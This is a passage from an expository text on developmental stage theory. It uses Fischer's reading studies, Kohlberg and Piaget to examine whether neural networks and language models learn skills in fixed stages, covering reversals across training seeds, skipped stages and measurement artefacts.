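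The overlapping waves model has no sharply separated stages, but its waves can still come in a regular order. *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model* describes eleven-year-olds who had to work out which way the last gear in a chain would turn. Their strategies fitted the expected order, from unskilled sensorimotor ones to abstract ones. Overlap does not rule out a sequence in the Markov-chain networks either. Park and colleagues described the networks' predictions as a changing mixture of four strategies.

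Kurt Fischer objected to the idea of a single staircase of stages, arguing that learners may take different routes. ASCD's *Webs of Skill* (2001) describes how his group at Harvard tested 120 pupils aged six to eight on six tasks with familiar words. The pupils had to define each word, identify its letters, recognise and produce rhymes for it, and read it in two ways. According to the standard theory, children develop letter skills and sound skills separately, then combine them to read. Most normal readers fitted this pattern. Others could read words such as "black" and "waffle" before they could manage the rhymes, and their reading and rhyming developed separately. In a third group, letter skills, rhyming and reading all developed separately from one another, and every child in this group had serious reading problems.

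Some children on the unusual routes scored normally on standard reading tests. A psychologist who knew only the standard sequence would have counted them as exceptions, or as children who were behind on the usual route. Fischer's group drew a branching diagram for each pupil and then looked for diagrams that appeared repeatedly, so if two children went through stages in opposite orders, that could be evidence of a second route.

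The same group also found that a child's level depends on help. A boy who couldn't rhyme "black" did so perfectly after his teacher offered him a choice of rhymes, then lost the skill again within minutes. So two children can appear to learn the same two tasks in opposite orders if one gets help with the earlier task and the other with the later one. Language models raise a similar problem, since a prompt with worked examples may reveal a skill that a bare question does not.

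### Four explanations of a reversal in a network

Suppose a researcher expects networks to learn skill A before skill B, and trains 100 of them on the same data with different seeds. Ninety-five learn A first, and five learn B first.

One response is that the five runs refute the claim. Piaget said that nobody could speak of a stage unless the order held in all environments, and in these runs the order failed even though the environment stayed the same. An order that nearly always holds is not enough, because most people learn to drive before they learn to sail, yet driving is not a stage on the way to sailing. If even one network acquired B without A, networks of that design do not need A to acquire B. This argument is sound provided that the reversals are real. If they are, the researcher should be able to retrain the five networks from the same seeds and find B first again, with fresh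 test questions and at any reasonable threshold.

Measured reversals may be errors, so a theory of fixed order that had to survive every one of them would fail even if it were true. Suppose A appears at step 1,000 and B at step 1,200 in every run, and measurement shifts each onset by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 steps. About 8 per cent of runs will then appear reversed, so finding five in 100 would be no surprise. If the error comes from short tests, using four times as many questions will roughly halve it, and only about 0.2 per cent of runs should still appear reversed. If the five reversals were genuine, the rate would stay at about five in 100. Anyone who has saved the checkpoints can retest them this way, whereas Kohlberg could not interview a 13-year-old again once he was 16.

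The order may also depend on the particular pairing of data and architecture. The theory of two-layer linear networks suggests this, because the same network learns the stronger pattern first, so changing the data can change the order. If so, a reversal after a change of data is not evidence against a fixed order within each pairing. Nearly every seed should show one order with the old data and the other with the new, and restoring the old data should restore the old order. Lee and colleagues' networks are a good candidate, because they learned a combined task before its parts when each sequence contained more combined examples, though the result comes from only two data seeds. The five runs above are not a candidate, because they had the same data and architecture as the other 95.

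This explanation can become unfalsifiable, since a researcher can always attribute a new reversal to a new pairing. To prevent that, researchers have to predict the order from a measured property of the data before training begins. This is easy in the linear network. If one pattern has strength 3 and another has strength 2, weakening the first to 1 should reverse the order. Nobody can yet calculate such strengths for most skills in language models.

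Finally, perhaps only some pairs of stages have a fixed order. If B needs A but B and C are independent, then C may come before, between or after A and B, and a reversal of B and C is not an exception. Fischer's branching diagrams have this form, as do separate staircase functions. Two independent staircases of two terms each allow six of the 24 possible orders. This claim is weaker than a single fixed sequence, but it predicts more precisely where reversals will occur. They should be common among independent pairs and absent among dependent ones, whatever the seed or the data. Blocking A during training should also prevent B, but blocking C should not affect B.

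A partial order is easy to find by chance after the fact. If five runs learn 91 skills in unrelated orders, each pair of skills has a one in 16 chance of appearing in the same order in all five, so about 256 of the 4,095 pairs will look fixed. With ten runs, about eight pairs still will. The researcher therefore has to name the dependent pairs in advance, or find them in one set of runs and check them in another, as Kohlberg's group did with its manual.

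More than one explanation can be right in a single experiment. Liu and colleagues' models learned some combined tasks before their components. Some of those combined tasks were probably a poor match for the simple tasks. In other cases, a model may have learned the answer whole, without needing the supposed prerequisite. Retesting could correct only the first kind of exception.

### When a stage never appears

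A researcher can compare the onsets of two reversed stages, but a skipped stage has no onset, which might be missing for three quite different reasons.

The stage may have fallen between checkpoints. If it lasts 200 steps and the researcher saves a checkpoint every 1,000, about eight runs in ten will miss it, assuming that its starting point varies from run to run. The stage will then appear to depend on the seed. Retraining one of the eight from the same seed, with a checkpoint every 50 steps, would show whether the stage occurred in that run.

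If the stage is still missing, it may be optional, meaning that some runs pass through it and others don't, even with the same data and settings. The detour states in modular addition are an example. An optional stage does not belong in an invariant sequence.

A network may also skip a stage because it is unnecessary for the data. In that case nearly every seed skips it with one dataset and shows it with another. The regression networks trained on four tasks or fewer never approached the general solution, and the Markov-chain networks hardly showed a single-token stage when all tokens were about equally common. Such skips limit the claim to data for which the missing stage is useful. They also show that the later stage does not depend on the earlier one, at least with the data where the skip occurs.

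Before deciding between these possibilities, a researcher should check that the skill is missing and not just unused. Crain describes experiments in which James Rest gave adolescents moral arguments from different stages. They understood the arguments from stages below their own but disliked them, and preferred the argument from the highest stage they heard. Someone who listened only to what they said unprompted might have thought they had lost the earlier reasoning or never had it. A network's output may likewise reflect only one of the strategies it can use. If the network passes a separate test of the seemingly missing skill as soon as it reaches the later stage, the skill and the later stage may have appeared together.

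Some children learn to read without going through the stage of combining letters and sounds. Rosalie Fink studied highly successful adults who had been dyslexic as students. They had become excellent readers but still had trouble with single words, especially new ones. So a learner who skips a stage can seem to reach the same final stage as one who doesn't, and differ only on unfamiliar material. Researchers who compare networks that did and did not skip a stage should test both on new kinds of examples as well as the usual ones.

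### Why a fixed order does not prove that there are stages

Now suppose that there are no exceptions. A network learns three skills, and its score on each rises smoothly according to

score = 1 − *e*^(−*rt*)

where *t* is the time and *r* is the rate for that skill. With rates of 3, 2 and 1, the scores reach 0.5 at times 0.23, 0.35 and 0.69. If a new seed changes each rate by no more than 10 per cent, the order can never change, and a thousand runs will agree perfectly. Yet nothing in these runs marks off one period from another. All three skills improve from the first moment, none of them affects the others, and the only boundaries are the ones that the researcher drew at 0.5.

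Anyone who claims that the network has stages therefore needs evidence of something besides order. Brainerd asked for a cause that researchers can measure separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Saying that a one-year-old sucks his thumb because he is in the oral stage only restates the behaviour, unless researchers can detect the oral stage in another way. His example of a better theory was George Coghill's account of salamander embryos, which first contract their muscles, then bend, coil, reverse the bend and swim. Coghill tied each step to changes in the nervous system he could observe independently. Dawson-Tunik, Fischer and Stein similarly argue in *Do Stages Belong at the Center of Developmental Theory?* that stages describe development and that a theory needs principles to explain it.

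Researchers can watch an attention head form and separately measure what the network can do, much as Coghill compared nerve growth with behavior in salamanders. Piaget had to infer children's stages from behavior alone. But a gradual internal change divided by a chosen threshold isn't enough to show a stage. It would be better evidence if several abilities appeared together when the structure formed and failed together when researchers disabled it.

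Other fixed orders may result from how the stages are measured. Suppose a language model has learned that "sat" follows "the cat" 60 per cent of the time and "a cat" 20 per cent of the time. If "the" comes before "cat" three-quarters of the time and "a" the rest, then "sat" follows "cat" half the time, because 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. A model that predicts accurately from two words therefore has the information it needs to predict from one, and by the same averaging, a model that predicts accurately from three words can predict from two. If a test measures whether the model has this information, no model can pass the test for a longer context before the test for a shorter one.

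This weakens but doesn't eliminate the evidence from Michaelov and colleagues' models, whose predictions came to resemble counts of longer and longer word sequences. They measured which counts a model's predictions resembled most, and a model can have the information for a shorter count without ever having relied on it.

Defenders of stages can fairly answer the charge of triviality by pointing out that prerequisites often have to be discovered. The induction circuit's need for previous-token heads, for example, became obvious only after somebody had found the circuit, because the definition of copying doesn't mention them. But this prerequisite tells us about the order in which a particular network learns only if that network uses the induction circuit.

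A claim that one skill must come before another can be false even when the first seems almost part of the second. In Fischer's study, most of the normal readers combined letters and sounds before they could read an English word, but other children read the same words without combining them.
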